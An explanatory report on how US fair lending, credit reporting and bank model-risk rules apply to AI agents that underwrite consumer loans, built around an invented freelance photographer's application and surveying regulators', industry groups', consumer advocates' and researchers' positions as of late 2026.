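# Fair lending law, model risk rules and AI agents that underwrite loans

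## How a loan is underwritten and what changes when an AI agent does it

Underwriting is how a lender decides whether to lend to someone, how much, and at what price. When the borrower is a US consumer, two bodies of rules apply. Fair lending and credit reporting law protects applicants by prohibiting discrimination on grounds such as race or sex and requiring lenders to give reasons to the people they turn down. Model risk management is the set of practices a bank uses to protect itself from the harm that wrong or misused models can do, and bank supervisors look for these practices. Both bodies of rules developed around human loan officers and formulas that turn a fixed list of facts into a number.

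Lenders have begun to use AI agents for parts of underwriting. An underwriting agent is a system built on a language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, that carries out the steps of a credit decision itself. It chooses which data to fetch and which tools to call. A full version also makes the decision and writes the letter to the applicant. Whether the older rules fit such a system depends on how its work differs from ordinary underwriting.

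### From application to letter

Most consumer loans go through the same stages, though the order varies by lender. The applicant submits an application listing their income, employer, requested loan amount and usually the loan's purpose. The lender gathers data, mainly a report from one of the national credit bureaus and, increasingly, records from the applicant's bank account. It then verifies the information, checking that the pay stub matches the stated income and that the applicant is who they claim to be. Next, the lender estimates the risk of default and applies its policy rules, which are fixed limits it sets itself, such as a maximum debt-to-income ratio (monthly debt payments divided by monthly income). It then approves the application, declines it, or offers a smaller or more expensive loan. Finally, the lender notifies the applicant of the decision. If it declines the application,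 it must send an adverse action notice that states the reasons or offers to provide them.

For a long time, loan officers did all of this alone, with a paper file. An officer could ask an applicant to explain a gap in employment. But two officers could read the same file and disagree, and their employer had no easy way to find out which was right.

A scorecard replaces the loan officer's hunch about risk with a sum of points for perhaps a dozen items. An applicant might gain 45 points for ten years at the same bank but only 20 for one year, and lose some for each recent late payment. To set the points, a statistician takes thousands of past accounts, marks the ones that went bad, and fits a formula (usually a logistic regression) in which each characteristic adds to or subtracts from the logarithm of the odds of repayment. The lender then rescales the result into numbers that are easier to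 use. On one common kind of scale, every 20 points doubles the odds. If a score of 600 means that 30 borrowers repay for each one who defaults, 620 means that 60 do, so the chance of default falls from about 3.2% to about 1.6%. Anyone with the scorecard can redo the sum by hand and see how each item affected the score.

Machine-learning models do the same job with many more inputs and no scorecard. A typical model adds up the results of hundreds of small decision trees, in which the effect of one fact can depend on several others. For example, a large credit card balance may matter much less if the applicant has savings. Upstart, an online lending platform, uses more than 2,500 data variables, according to StockStory's *Upstart (NASDAQ:UPST) Exceeds Q2 CY2026 Expectations, Stock Jumps 11.3%* (2026). Recalculating such a model's score by hand is impractical. Explaining a single score takes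 extra software, and people disagree about which method to use.

Still, scorecards and machine-learning models are both scoring models, meaning fixed models that turn set inputs about an applicant into a number, such as a probability of default. The developer knows the inputs in advance, and the same inputs give the same number until someone replaces the model. A scoring model handles only one of the stages above. People, or software that follows hand-written rules, do the rest.

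### What an agent adds

Lenders automated much of "the rest" years ago. *Auto Lenders Hand Underwriting and Collections to AI Agents*, a newsletter from Cobalt Intelligence, which sells verification tools to lenders, distinguishes agents from automated rules. A rule runs when its condition is met, while an agent receives a goal and plans the steps towards it without a person approving each one.

An agent works in a loop. A program gives the language model the goal, the lender's credit policy, the file so far and a list of tools, such as "pull a credit report", "run the scoring model" or "message the applicant". The language model produces text that names a tool and its inputs. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the file and sends everything back to the language model. The loop repeats until the language model produces a decision. A run is one complete pass through one application,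 including every step, tool call and output. The scoring model is still used, but as one of the agent's tools.

Commercial systems often split the work among several agents. HousingWire reports that Tinman, the online mortgage lender Better's platform, has an "underwriting orchestrator" that sends work to specialised agents. Some read documents and others apply the guidelines of the investors who will buy the loan.

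With a scorecard, every applicant answers the same questions, but an agent chooses its own steps and may look for evidence about one applicant that it doesn't look for about a similar one. An agent also reads free text, such as the description on each line of a bank statement or a letter explaining a missed payment, which can contain a lot of information that no scorecard designer would have included. When the agent converses with an applicant, what the applicant types becomes part of the evidence, as does the fact that the agent asked.

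An AI agent's decisions are also less repeatable. A language model normally picks each word, or piece of a word, at random from a set of probabilities, so the agent can take a different step when it processes the same file again, and a small early difference can affect the outcome. An operator can switch off the random selection, which greatly reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it, because tiny numerical differences in how the computers process a request can still change which word is picked when two are almost equally likely.

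Finally, the lender often builds its agent on a vendor's model instead of training its own. HousingWire reports that Better's customer-facing agent, Betsy, runs on OpenAI's models. The vendor may update or retire such a model on a schedule unrelated to lending.

### An invented application

The following case is made up, numbers included, but it is the sort of file on which these differences matter.

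A freelance photographer applies online for a $15,000 personal loan over four years to pay for a wedding. She reports an income of $60,000 a year. Her existing debt payments are $1,150 a month, and the new loan would add about $425. The lender's policy caps the debt-to-income ratio at 40%, based on "stable, verified income", which the underwriter has to work out.

The agent starts with her bank statements. Her deposits over six months are $7,900, $2,100, $6,400, $1,800, $8,300 and $3,500. They vary widely but average $5,000, which matches what she said. The statements also show weekly payments to a church and transfers to relatives abroad. The agent pulls her credit report and calls the scoring model, which returns a 6% probability of default. The lender's cut-off is 8%, so she passes. The agent then messages her to ask for last year's tax return, and she uploads it the next day. It shows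 a profit of $41,000 after business expenses, or about $3,417 a month. The agent declines the loan and drafts the letter.

The outcome depends on which income figure the agent used. Based on her average deposits over six months, her debts with the new loan would take 31.5% of her income, well inside the limit. Based on her tax return, they would take 46%. There are reasons to use either figure. Lenders regularly ask self-employed borrowers for tax returns because deposits include money that goes to expenses, but some deductions, such as depreciation on a camera, don't reduce the cash she has to repay with. A careful lender might specify in its policy which figure to use, but this one left the choice to the agent. On a second run, the agent might accept the average deposits, never ask for the tax return, and approve her.

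It is also arguable whether the irregular deposits or the tax return was the reason for the decline, because the deposits prompted the request for the return, but the return produced the failing ratio. The agent could also see the church payments and foreign transfers throughout the run. These hint at religion and national origin, and the arithmetic doesn't show whether they made the agent more inclined to investigate further.

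### Which laws apply and who enforces them

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) bans discrimination in any part of a credit transaction on grounds that include race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. Regulation B is the federal regulation that implements it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) governs credit reports and requires lenders to notify applicants when they use a report against them. The Fair Housing Act bans discrimination in housing, including in loans to buy, build, repair or improve a home, so it would cover a mortgage but not the photographer's wedding loan.

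Federal and state agencies share enforcement, and which of them oversee a lender depends mostly on its charter. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B and has authority to examine banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and some non-bank lenders, for compliance with federal consumer law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks and federal savings associations. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises those that have not. Their home states supervise both groups. States also license non-bank lenders and enforce their own lending and discrimination laws.

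Bank supervisors oversee model risk management. The OCC and the Federal Reserve issued guidance on it in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted that guidance in June 2017 (OCC, 2026). The April 2026 guidance that replaced it excludes generative and agentic AI. Neither version is addressed to companies without a bank charter, and Cobalt Intelligence says the 2011 guidance never bound non-bank lenders directly.

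Bank model guidance reaches many online lending companies indirectly, through partner banks. These companies arrange loans that a partner bank makes in its own name, which makes the bank the legal lender. The bank's supervisor expects it to control the risks of the models it relies on, whoever built them, and the bank passes those demands on to the company by contract. Upstart works this way with more than 100 banks and credit unions. *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?* (Pape, 2026) reports that the company wants a national bank of its own to become its "primary originator" and displace the partners that are now lenders of record. The OCC would then supervise the lending bank directly. Bank model guidance hardly affects a non-bank that lends its own money under state licences, because it has neither a bank charter nor a partner bank.

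### How far lenders have gone by late 2026

The best overview from a public body is the OCC's *Semiannual Risk Perspective Spring 2026* (2026), published on May 7. The agency found banks taking a "measured approach" to generative and agentic AI, generally with a narrow purpose, guardrails and a human in the loop. It had mainly seen them use the technology in tools for productivity and customer experience. The OCC added that banks "may consider" using it for "material financial decisions", which implies that few were doing so. This is good evidence because OCC examiners have direct access to the banks they supervise, but the report gives no counts, most of its data stop at the end of 2025, and it doesn't cover non-bank lenders.

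In its fall 2025 report, the OCC noted that some banks were deploying sophisticated AI models to improve credit underwriting, according to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). That description fits a machine-learning scoring model at least as well as an agent, so it doesn't establish that banks were using agents to underwrite loans.

TD, a Canadian bank with a large US business, has the clearest documented case of an agent that assists with underwriting while a person still decides. Crosman (2026) reported in *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* that the bank's first AI agent gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications. According to Banking Exchange, the agent sorts the client's documents, extracts the key information, calculates income, compares the figures with selected policy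 requirements, looks for discrepancies, and writes a summary memo for the underwriter. TD says the agent cut the time from an average of 15 hours to under three minutes. PYMNTS's *Mortgage Underwriters Get an AI Agent Assist* makes clear that this is the time before a human underwriter can open the file.

Saying that an agent "assists" an underwriter can understate its influence on the decision. TD's agent calculates income, and in the photographer's case the income figure settled the loan. If an agent had put $3,417 in a memo and a busy underwriter had accepted it without checking, the underwriter's signature would have made little difference.

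Better claims to go further. In the earnings call transcript carried by MarketBeat's *Better Home & Finance Q3 2025 Earnings Report* (2025), chief executive Vishal Garg told investors that Betsy can do the work of a loan officer, processor, underwriter and closer. He said the company's AI underwriting had approved over 61% of locked loans (those on which the borrower has fixed an interest rate) and that he saw a path to 75% and then 90%. These figures are for approvals, and automated approval is not new in mortgages. Fannie Mae's software has returned recommendations since the 1990s. Garg also did not make clear how much of the approval work the language model did and how much Tinman's older matching engine did.

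Garg said that since September 2025, no human underwriter at Better may decline a loan without first checking with Betsy, the AI agent, for a way to restructure it so that it can be approved. People therefore still made the decision to decline. Applicants are probably more comfortable with that than with an agent declining loans itself.

Better also sells the engine to other lenders through ChatGPT. HousingWire reports that loan officers get back a "decision-ready" status in a median of 2 minutes 24 seconds, compared with an industry average of about 21 days. Both figures come from the company, and the comparison seems generous to Better, since the 21 days presumably include a lot of time spent waiting for people to send information.

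A loan can be fully automated without an AI agent. Upstart says more than 90% of its loans are fully automated "with no human intervention by Upstart", but published descriptions suggest that it uses a large scoring model with automated checks around it, rather than a language model that chooses its own steps. The percentage also counts only loans, so it leaves out applicants who didn't get one.

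Beyond these named lenders, the evidence is mostly marketing. The software company Automation Anywhere says that one car lender cut its approval cycle by 88% with agents. Cobalt Intelligence's newsletter repeats the figure but warns that the lender is unnamed and that outsiders can't check it. The newsletter also cites trade press reports of car lenders using agents across underwriting, compliance and collections, though the underwriting tasks it describes are mostly ones like drafting memos. The headline of PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026) rests largely on a vendor's product launch and a survey of more than 150 mortgage professionals. Over half of them expected AI underwriting and credit score analysis to change their business more than any other technology available in 2026, but that doesn't show how many lenders use it. Business lending may be moving faster.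 PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes AI tools that score borrowers and draft loan memos, often at banks that have not updated their own rules.

As of early December 2026, no public source documents a US consumer lender whose language-model agent handles applications from first contact to final decline with no person involved. The photographer's loan goes a step beyond known practice, although vendors already sell most of the parts. Such a lender could exist without outsiders knowing, because bank examination findings are confidential and a company has little reason to advertise that software alone turns people down. Supervisors seem to expect questions about AI credit decisions, since the framework the OCC (2026) issued in November to help its examiners assess banks' AI lists credit decisioning first among everyday uses.

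## The main views on whether existing rules fit underwriting agents

People who write about AI and credit tend to take one of four positions on whether existing rules are adequate for agents that decide loans. Bank regulators and trade groups mostly think existing duties are enough, and that new rules would hold back tools that help people get credit. Consumer advocates think the rules don't protect applicants enough. Many researchers would let an agent gather and summarise evidence but leave the decision to a fixed model, written rules or a person. Others, several of them in risk management, would let agents decide once banks can validate them in a way that suits how agents work.

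Few of these people have a lender like the photographer's in mind. They often use "AI" to mean a scoring model, so some of their evidence applies only partly to agents.

### Existing duties are enough

A lender's duties under ECOA are the same whether a loan officer, a scorecard or an agent made the decision. Some therefore argue that a bank whose agent cannot meet those duties is already breaking the law, and that a separate rule for AI would add paperwork but no protection. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA, 2025), which represents retail banks, took this view in comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, calling the federal framework "well-positioned to accommodate AI". But it wanted banks, non-bank lenders and examiners to share a clear understanding of what regulators expect.

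Some of the industry's criticism is aimed at examiners rather than statutes. PYMNTS reports that the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, complained that examiners sometimes apply outdated compliance expectations to AI, making banks hesitant to modernise. The institute urged regulators to weigh "the risks of not innovating", but it was discussing fraud, where criminals already use AI, rather than lending.

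In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Patrick Harker (2026), president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia until 2025, puts more trust in those same examiners. He accepts that recent federal guidance stopped short of issuing rules for banks' use of AI, but argues that examiners already have tools to make sure the systems operate safely. Examination suits a technology that changes quickly, because an examiner can look at one bank's agent, read its logs and ask for changes within months, while a new regulation often takes years. In *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, Pape (2026) reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use.

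The rest of the case is about access to credit. In April 2025 Rodney Hood, then the acting head of the OCC, called the agency a "champion" of using AI to expand access, according to RegReport's *Acting OCC leader sees AI as powerful* (2025). His examples were rent payments and cash flow, which can show that someone with a thin credit history can repay. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, also said that AI can widen access. She wants banks to decide for themselves how best to use new technology, Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman*. A week earlier she had called for lighter regulation of low-risk AI, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman*. An agent that turns people down for loans is presumably not low-risk.

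None of these officials proposes to relax fair lending law for AI. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes the OCC as supporting AI in banks' "core functions" as long as they comply with applicable laws. The agency is reviewing its own expectations of banks, which it can change without Congress.

Some evidence supports the claim about access. PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026) reports that a new model at Affirm, which lends to shoppers at the checkout, approved eligible people whom its older models had declined, including some with no FICO score. If those borrowers repay, the older models were turning away good customers, but approvals alone can't show that. Affirm's system also scores applicants in real time and isn't an agent that looks for documents. An agent might widen access further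 by asking a freelancer to explain her deposits where a scorecard would just mark her down, which is plausible but still conjecture.

Harker's argument also depends on examiners being willing and able to use their tools. In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC set new standards for supervisory warnings and enforcement actions. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the agencies want examiners to focus on material financial risks rather than process and documentation. But much of what an examiner would want to see from an underwriting agent is process and documentation, such as logs of each run, records of who changed the instructions, and evidence that the letters match the decisions. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked the regulators to scrap the new limits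 because of AI, though her concern was mostly about security.

### The rules leave applicants exposed

On August 14, 2026, two consumer-side organisations, Better Markets and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), answered a request for information from Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee. Better Markets is a nonprofit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, and the NCLC works on behalf of low-income consumers.

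Both the National Consumer Law Center and the bankers think the law covers AI. The Center (2026) says that federal consumer protection law is "agnostic to underlying technologies used", which is close to what the bankers say. They disagree about whether anyone will make lenders obey the law, and about what an applicant can do if lenders don't.

Better Markets' *Response to the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' Request for Information* (2026) argues that a lender should not underwrite with an AI system that cannot produce a specific and accurate reason for turning someone down. The lender would have to prove that the system can do this before using it, so a rejected applicant would not have to prove afterwards that it can't. Lenders could not use a model's complexity as an excuse for not explaining a decision. They would have to tell applicants when AI played a material part in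 a decision and give them a workable way to contest errors. Independent auditors would check the system after launch, and the lender would keep the inputs, model versions and decision records needed to reconstruct any individual case. In the photographer's case, the lender would have to be able to show when the agent asked for her tax return and which income figure it used.

Better Markets also objects that the CFPB rescinded its guidance on explaining AI credit denials and that the agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the 2026 guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". It argues that the 2011 guidance treated novelty and complexity as increasing model risk, so the agencies have exempted the systems that most need checking. It wants the guidance to cover these systems again, with expectations tailored to the technology. An opinion article in RealClearMarkets, *Bank Regulatory Rules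 Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026), makes the same complaint and says the guidance "no longer covers what banks actually do".

Better Markets also criticized the OCC examiner framework published in November. Later that month the group issued a report calling for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models, and followed it with a fact sheet on the framework. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group says the OCC ignored the risk that AI will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason and left banks to work out how AI affects fair lending. Phillip Basil, a director at Better Markets, added that the framework omits a basic principle of supervision, that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. He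 also found it inconsistent on whether AI is a separate risk category, which affects the limits and controls a bank sets. His colleague Evan LeFlore gave the OCC some credit for addressing AI at all.

The NCLC focuses more on gaps in the applicant's own rights. An FCRA notice names the credit bureau and tells the applicant how to get a free copy of the file, but it need not state what in the file caused the refusal. The duty applies only if the lender used a consumer report, and many courts have held that individuals cannot sue if they never receive the notice. ECOA fills part of this gap for credit by requiring reasons. The NCLC wants people across financial services to know when a company used an AI model against them, to get specific reasons and to have a right to dispute the outcome. It rejects safe harbours, sandboxes and federal pre-emption of state law, even in limited forms, because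 they would shift the burden of misconduct from the companies that can control it to the people it hurts.

The NCLC also says AI models should be fair, statistically sound and "replicable". An agent whose decision can change from one run to the next is not replicable, at least in the ordinary sense of the word.

The two sides can interpret the same data differently, as with the rent records that Hood wants lenders to use. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. It also notes that a borrower's rights after a refusal based on rental history depend on how the lender obtained the record. An agent that chooses where to get rental records may therefore determine which rights the applicant has, without anyone intending it.

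Some officials hold views between those of these two camps. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in an interview published as NCRC's *Michael Barr* (2026) that "it shouldn't matter whether you're a Fintech or a bank" in obeying fair lending law. But he had also said he worried that the US would lower its guardrails too far, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Calls for Guardrails as Financial Sector Adopts AI* (2025).

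The advocates cite real cases, but these involve scoring models rather than agents. Better Markets cites a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025 between the Massachusetts attorney general and Earnest Operations, a student lender whose model used the default rates of applicants' colleges and produced worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. It also says that CFPB examiners found banks that could not explain their AI scoring models' denials as the law requires. In both cases, outside scrutiny found problems that the lenders had missed or tolerated. A banker could fairly add that the authorities used powers they already had. Better Markets partly concedes this, saying that much of what is needed requires no new statutes, only agencies with the will and staff to enforce existing ones.

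### Agents gather the evidence and something fixed decides

Researchers who build credit systems often divide up the work. *CredWise* (2026) describes a design in which a conventional model estimates the risk of default, a retrieval tool finds the relevant passages of lending policy, and a language model helps present the results. The design keeps each kind of evidence separate and traceable, and a human reviewer makes the decision.

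The main attraction is that the reasons for a decision are easier to establish. If the photographer's lender had limited its agent to filling in fields such as income and monthly debts, ordinary software would have calculated her debt-to-income ratio and applied the cap. The lender could have told her in the letter that her debts were too high for her income, and anyone could have checked the calculation.

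If a language model makes a credit decision and then explains it, there is no such sum to check. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that these models write fluently even when the text is not grounded in their input, and that an ungrounded credit rationale can be more persuasive than the correct one. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) examined language models on two tasks. In one, they were given a ranking of the factors behind a credit model's output and had to preserve it in their explanation. In the other, they had to work out the ranking themselves. The paper concluded that language models are best used to narrate rankings produced by an auditable method and should not replace that method.

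Mortgage lenders have a commercial reason to want the same thing. A lender that sells a loan promises the buyer that the loan met certain standards, and may have to buy it back if it didn't. Chang (2026) argues in *AI Trust Gaps Challenge Mortgage Rep and Warrant Model* that AI decisions that can vary between runs limit the audit trail across vendors, which raises the risk of repurchase.

Banks' practices look similar, as far as outsiders can tell. TD's agent goes no further than writing a memo for the underwriter. Thomson Reuters' *Banks are using AI to review loans* describes banks that use AI to refresh credit scores, update collateral values and match terms in loan documents, but typically not to set the allowance for loans that may go unpaid. Setting that allowance is an accounting decision about a whole portfolio, so this limit is only indirect evidence of how banks would treat an individual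 applicant.

Vendors also make the argument, but less carefully. Multimodal's *What Claude Got Right About AI* (2026) says that regulated credit decisions need deterministic outputs and validation under SR 11-7, and that language models provide neither. It appeared in June 2026, two months after the agencies rescinded SR 11-7, and the company instead recommends "purpose-built agents", which it has an interest in selling. SAS (2026), another vendor, at least shows what the design looks like in small-business lending. Rules and scorecards run first, and a language model then writes commentary on the result.

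The trouble with this division is that gathering evidence involves decisions. The photographer failed a fixed cap, but only because of the income figure the agent had chosen. A lender can hardly write a rule for every ambiguous document, so a person or an agent still has to make some judgements. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a prototype that turned a bank's policy documents into machine-readable rules and checked loan files against them. The prototype extracted the rules very consistently and captured all those an expert had marked as critical. But some rules called for business judgement or for information held in other systems, and the checker sometimes flagged violations that weren't there. The researchers concluded that it should support human experts and not replace them.

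### Agents may decide, with validation built for them

The 2026 guidance also drew responses from people who want banks to use agents but think the old way of checking models won't work on them. In American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Chris Stanley argues that banks could validate a traditional credit model before launch because it took defined inputs and followed a documented method. He writes that validation before deployment is "nearly impossible" for the newest models, because vendors update them continuously and staff use them in ways the developers never anticipated. He wants banks to govern how these tools are used by knowing the risk, where each output goes and who is accountable for it. He also reads the 2026 guidance as recognising, unlike the 2011 guidance, that going without models carries risk.

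Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, agrees that rigidly applying the 2011 guidance to language models was slowing careful deployment. It says the OCC was right to remove a framework that didn't fit, but that removing it without a replacement creates risk. Agents increase that risk because one agent's output becomes the next one's input, so a mistake can spread through a process before anyone notices. In lending, a misread bank statement could lead to a wrong income figure, then a wrong ratio, then a false reason in a letter. The article's test for a bank is whether it can name the person, rather than a committee or department, accountable for each agent.

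Sultan Meghji gives banks more conservative advice, which falls between this position and the view that existing rules are enough. He would have a bank put high-risk AI through its existing model risk programme and document where the programme fits poorly, for instance because outputs vary or the vendor keeps changing the model. The bank would then record a compensating control for each gap.

Researchers have begun to propose parts of a new regime. *Pramana* (2026) describes an underwriting agent that issues three verifiable records with each decision. One ties the data to its stored source, one states the verdict, and one quotes the policy the agent applied, with a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change to the text. An examiner could retrieve the records and rerun the checks. The worked example uses New York's rules for insurers, but the same records would make sense for a loan.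 Rerunning the check gives exactly the same result if a fixed rule engine verifies the verdict. But if a language model verifies it, the examiner can replay the model's input and output without proving that the quoted policy led to the verdict.

Another proposal is to audit the steps as well as the results. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) applied a method designed for hiring to simulated loan decisions, in which agents acting as credit analyst, risk officer and borrower advocate assessed applicants before an underwriting review. The audit compares approvals, intermediate scores and how much scrutiny each applicant received. A check of approval rates alone could miss an agent that asks applicants with transfers abroad for tax returns more often, as long as most of them eventually get their loans. The paper presents the simulation as a test of the method and does not recommend deploying such agents.

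A bank could also let the model decide only when it is confident. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) tested five small language models on about 8,400 financial statement reports. For one of them, Llama 3, the paper proposed accepting the model's decision when entropy was below 0.164 and perplexity below 47.824, and sending every other case to an expert. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, and perplexity is low when the model predicts the text well. Both measure the model's certainty, but a model can be certain of a wrong answer. The models were also much weaker than those available in late 2026, so the paper's specific figures are less useful than its general approach.

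Better Markets wants proof before deployment, but Stanley says that banks can hardly provide it. If he is right, a bank that relies on monitoring will find some of its agent's mistakes only after the agent has wrongly turned down applicants. Supporters of agents could answer that banks also find human underwriters' mistakes this way, since nobody validates people in advance, but one agent can repeat the same mistake across thousands of applications.

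### Where the views part

Three of the disagreements are about what the law and the supervisors require.

- What counts as a specific reason when an agent decides? For credit scoring systems, the official commentary on Regulation B says that reasons must "relate only to those factors actually scored", as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out. An agent may have read hundreds of lines of text without scoring any of them.
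- When is a lender liable for unequal results that it did not intend? The same paper notes that a 2026 rule removed the effects test from Regulation B but kept the notice requirement and the ban on disparate treatment. The fewer routes to liability remain, the less the existing duties protect applicants from proxies.
- What must a bank do about an agent today, when the guidance on model risk leaves agents out but examiners still ask about them?

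The others are questions of fact, and the answers could change as the models do.

- Do the reasons an agent gives match what actually produced its decision?
- Do language models treat similar applicants differently according to race, sex or other protected characteristics?
- Can testing before launch show how an agent will behave on real applications, and for how long do the results hold once the vendor changes the model?
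- Does a person who reviews an agent's work catch its mistakes, or mostly approve what it has prepared?

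## What a lender must tell an applicant it turns down

Congress amended ECOA in 1976 to require lenders to give reasons when they turn down an applicant. The senators behind the requirement expected that lenders who knew they would have to explain a refusal would be less likely to discriminate, and that rejected applicants would learn what was wrong with their credit, according to the committee report quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. The report's examples of useful reasons were a short residence in the area, a recent change of job and too much debt, all of which a loan officer could find on an application form.

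### The notice under Regulation B

Under the CFPB's definitions, adverse action includes refusing credit in "substantially the amount or on substantially the terms requested", unless the lender makes a counteroffer and the applicant takes it. It also includes refusing an application for a higher credit limit, and closing an account or worsening its terms when the lender doesn't do the same to nearly all accounts of that class. It doesn't include refusing a loan because the lender doesn't offer that type of credit or because the law forbids the loan.

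The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* and its official commentary set out the deadlines for notices and what they must contain. A lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant whether it has approved it, declined it or made a counteroffer. It also has 30 days to notify the applicant after taking adverse action on an incomplete application or an existing account. If the applicant doesn't accept a counteroffer, the lender has 90 days from making the offer to send an adverse action notice.

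The notice must be in writing and include the action taken, the lender's name and address, a standard paragraph on ECOA's ban on discrimination, and the name of the federal agency that oversees the lender. It must also either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can have them within 30 days if she asks within 60. Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may do all of this orally.

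Under the regulation, a lender can't simply tell an applicant that she didn't meet its internal standards or policies, or that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the commentary, the reasons it gives "must relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". No specific number of reasons is required, though more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short.

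This makes the notice less informative than an applicant might expect. The photographer's lender could write only "debt-to-income ratio." She wouldn't learn that the agent had used the $3,417 a month on her tax return instead of the $5,000 in her deposits, which is probably what she would want to dispute.

### The separate FCRA notices

The FCRA duties depend on where the lender got its information. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1681m. Requirements on users of consumer reports*, a lender must notify the applicant when it bases adverse action "in whole or in part" on anything in a consumer report. If it used a credit score, it must disclose the score. *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI* (Dankworth, Gesser and colleagues, 2023) lists what must accompany the score, including the range of possible scores, the date, the factors that hurt the score and the company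 that supplied it.

Lenders have a lighter duty for information from other third parties. They must disclose its nature if the applicant asks, but not necessarily its source, as Dankworth and colleagues explain. A similar rule applies to information from the lender's corporate affiliates, under which the applicant has 60 days to ask in writing and the lender has 30 days to answer, according to Mastercard. An approval can also require a notice, because a different part of the FCRA covers credit granted on "materially less favorable terms", as RegAlert notes.

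Whether the lender owes the photographer an FCRA notice may depend on where the agent found her $1,150 in existing monthly debt payments. If the figure came from her credit report, the refusal rested partly on that report, and the lender owes her the notice even though she passed the scoring model. If it came from her application form, the lender might argue that the report played no part. A cautious lender would send the notice anyway, since one letter can include both sets of disclosures. If the agent had also looked up online reviews of her photography business and counted them against her, a standard paragraph about credit reports wouldn't cover that. The lender could add the right paragraph only if it knew what the agent had done.

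The notice required by the Fair Credit Reporting Act can't replace the one required by the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), or vice versa. Telling an applicant that a credit report contributed to the refusal doesn't satisfy ECOA, and neither does listing the factors that lowered her credit score. If the lender declined her because of late payments, the ECOA notice has to list late payments as a reason.

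### The photographer's application, step by step

Suppose the photographer asks the lender's chat agent, before applying, whether someone with her income could borrow $15,000. If the agent explains the 40% cap and offers her an application form, she has only made an inquiry, and the lender owes her no notice. If the agent weighs her figures, concludes that the lender would decline her and tells her so, the lender has treated her question as an application and owes her an adverse action notice. The test is how the lender responds, whatever the consumer asked, according to the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*.

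Human employees can make this mistake too, and Consumer Compliance Outlook advises lenders to train them to avoid it. The risk seems greater with a chat agent, because developers train language models to give helpful, direct answers, and a consumer who asks "would I qualify?" wants one. The lender may not realize that it owes the consumer a notice, since its systems show no application. A written policy of accepting only formal applications wouldn't protect it, because under the commentary the lender's actual practices count. If the conversation is by phone, the agent has to ask for a name and address so that the lender can send a written notice. A discouraging answer can also break a separate rule against suggesting that the lender would reject someone because of a protected characteristic. The CFPB narrowed that rule in 2026.

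A freelance photographer applies for a loan, and the agent asks for her tax return. Regulation B lets lenders decide what information they need, provided they collect it with reasonable diligence. The lender has 30 days to notify her of its decision once her application is complete, which means once it has everything it "regularly obtains and considers" for that type of credit, including any additional information it has requested from her. With a fixed checklist, that date is easy to establish. If an agent asks one freelancer for a tax return but not the next, it is hard to say which documents the lender regularly obtains. The photographer uploads her return the next day, so this makes little difference in her case. But an agent that kept asking for one more document could put off the deadline for weeks, limited only by the diligence requirement.

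Suppose she never sends the return. The lender can send a written notice of incompleteness, which must specify the missing information, set a reasonable deadline and warn her that the lender will otherwise stop considering the application. If she misses the deadline, the lender owes her no further notice. The lender may ask informally first, but if she doesn't respond, it must still send a formal notice within the original 30 days. An agent's chat message asking "could you send me last year's tax return?" is in writing, but it wouldn't count as the formal notice because it has no deadline or warning.

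The lender could instead decline her because the application is incomplete, but only if the file lacks enough data for a decision. Otherwise, the lender must give its actual reasons and can't cite the missing document. In this invented case, a second run might approve her on her bank deposits alone, which would make it hard for the lender to defend having told her the file was insufficient.

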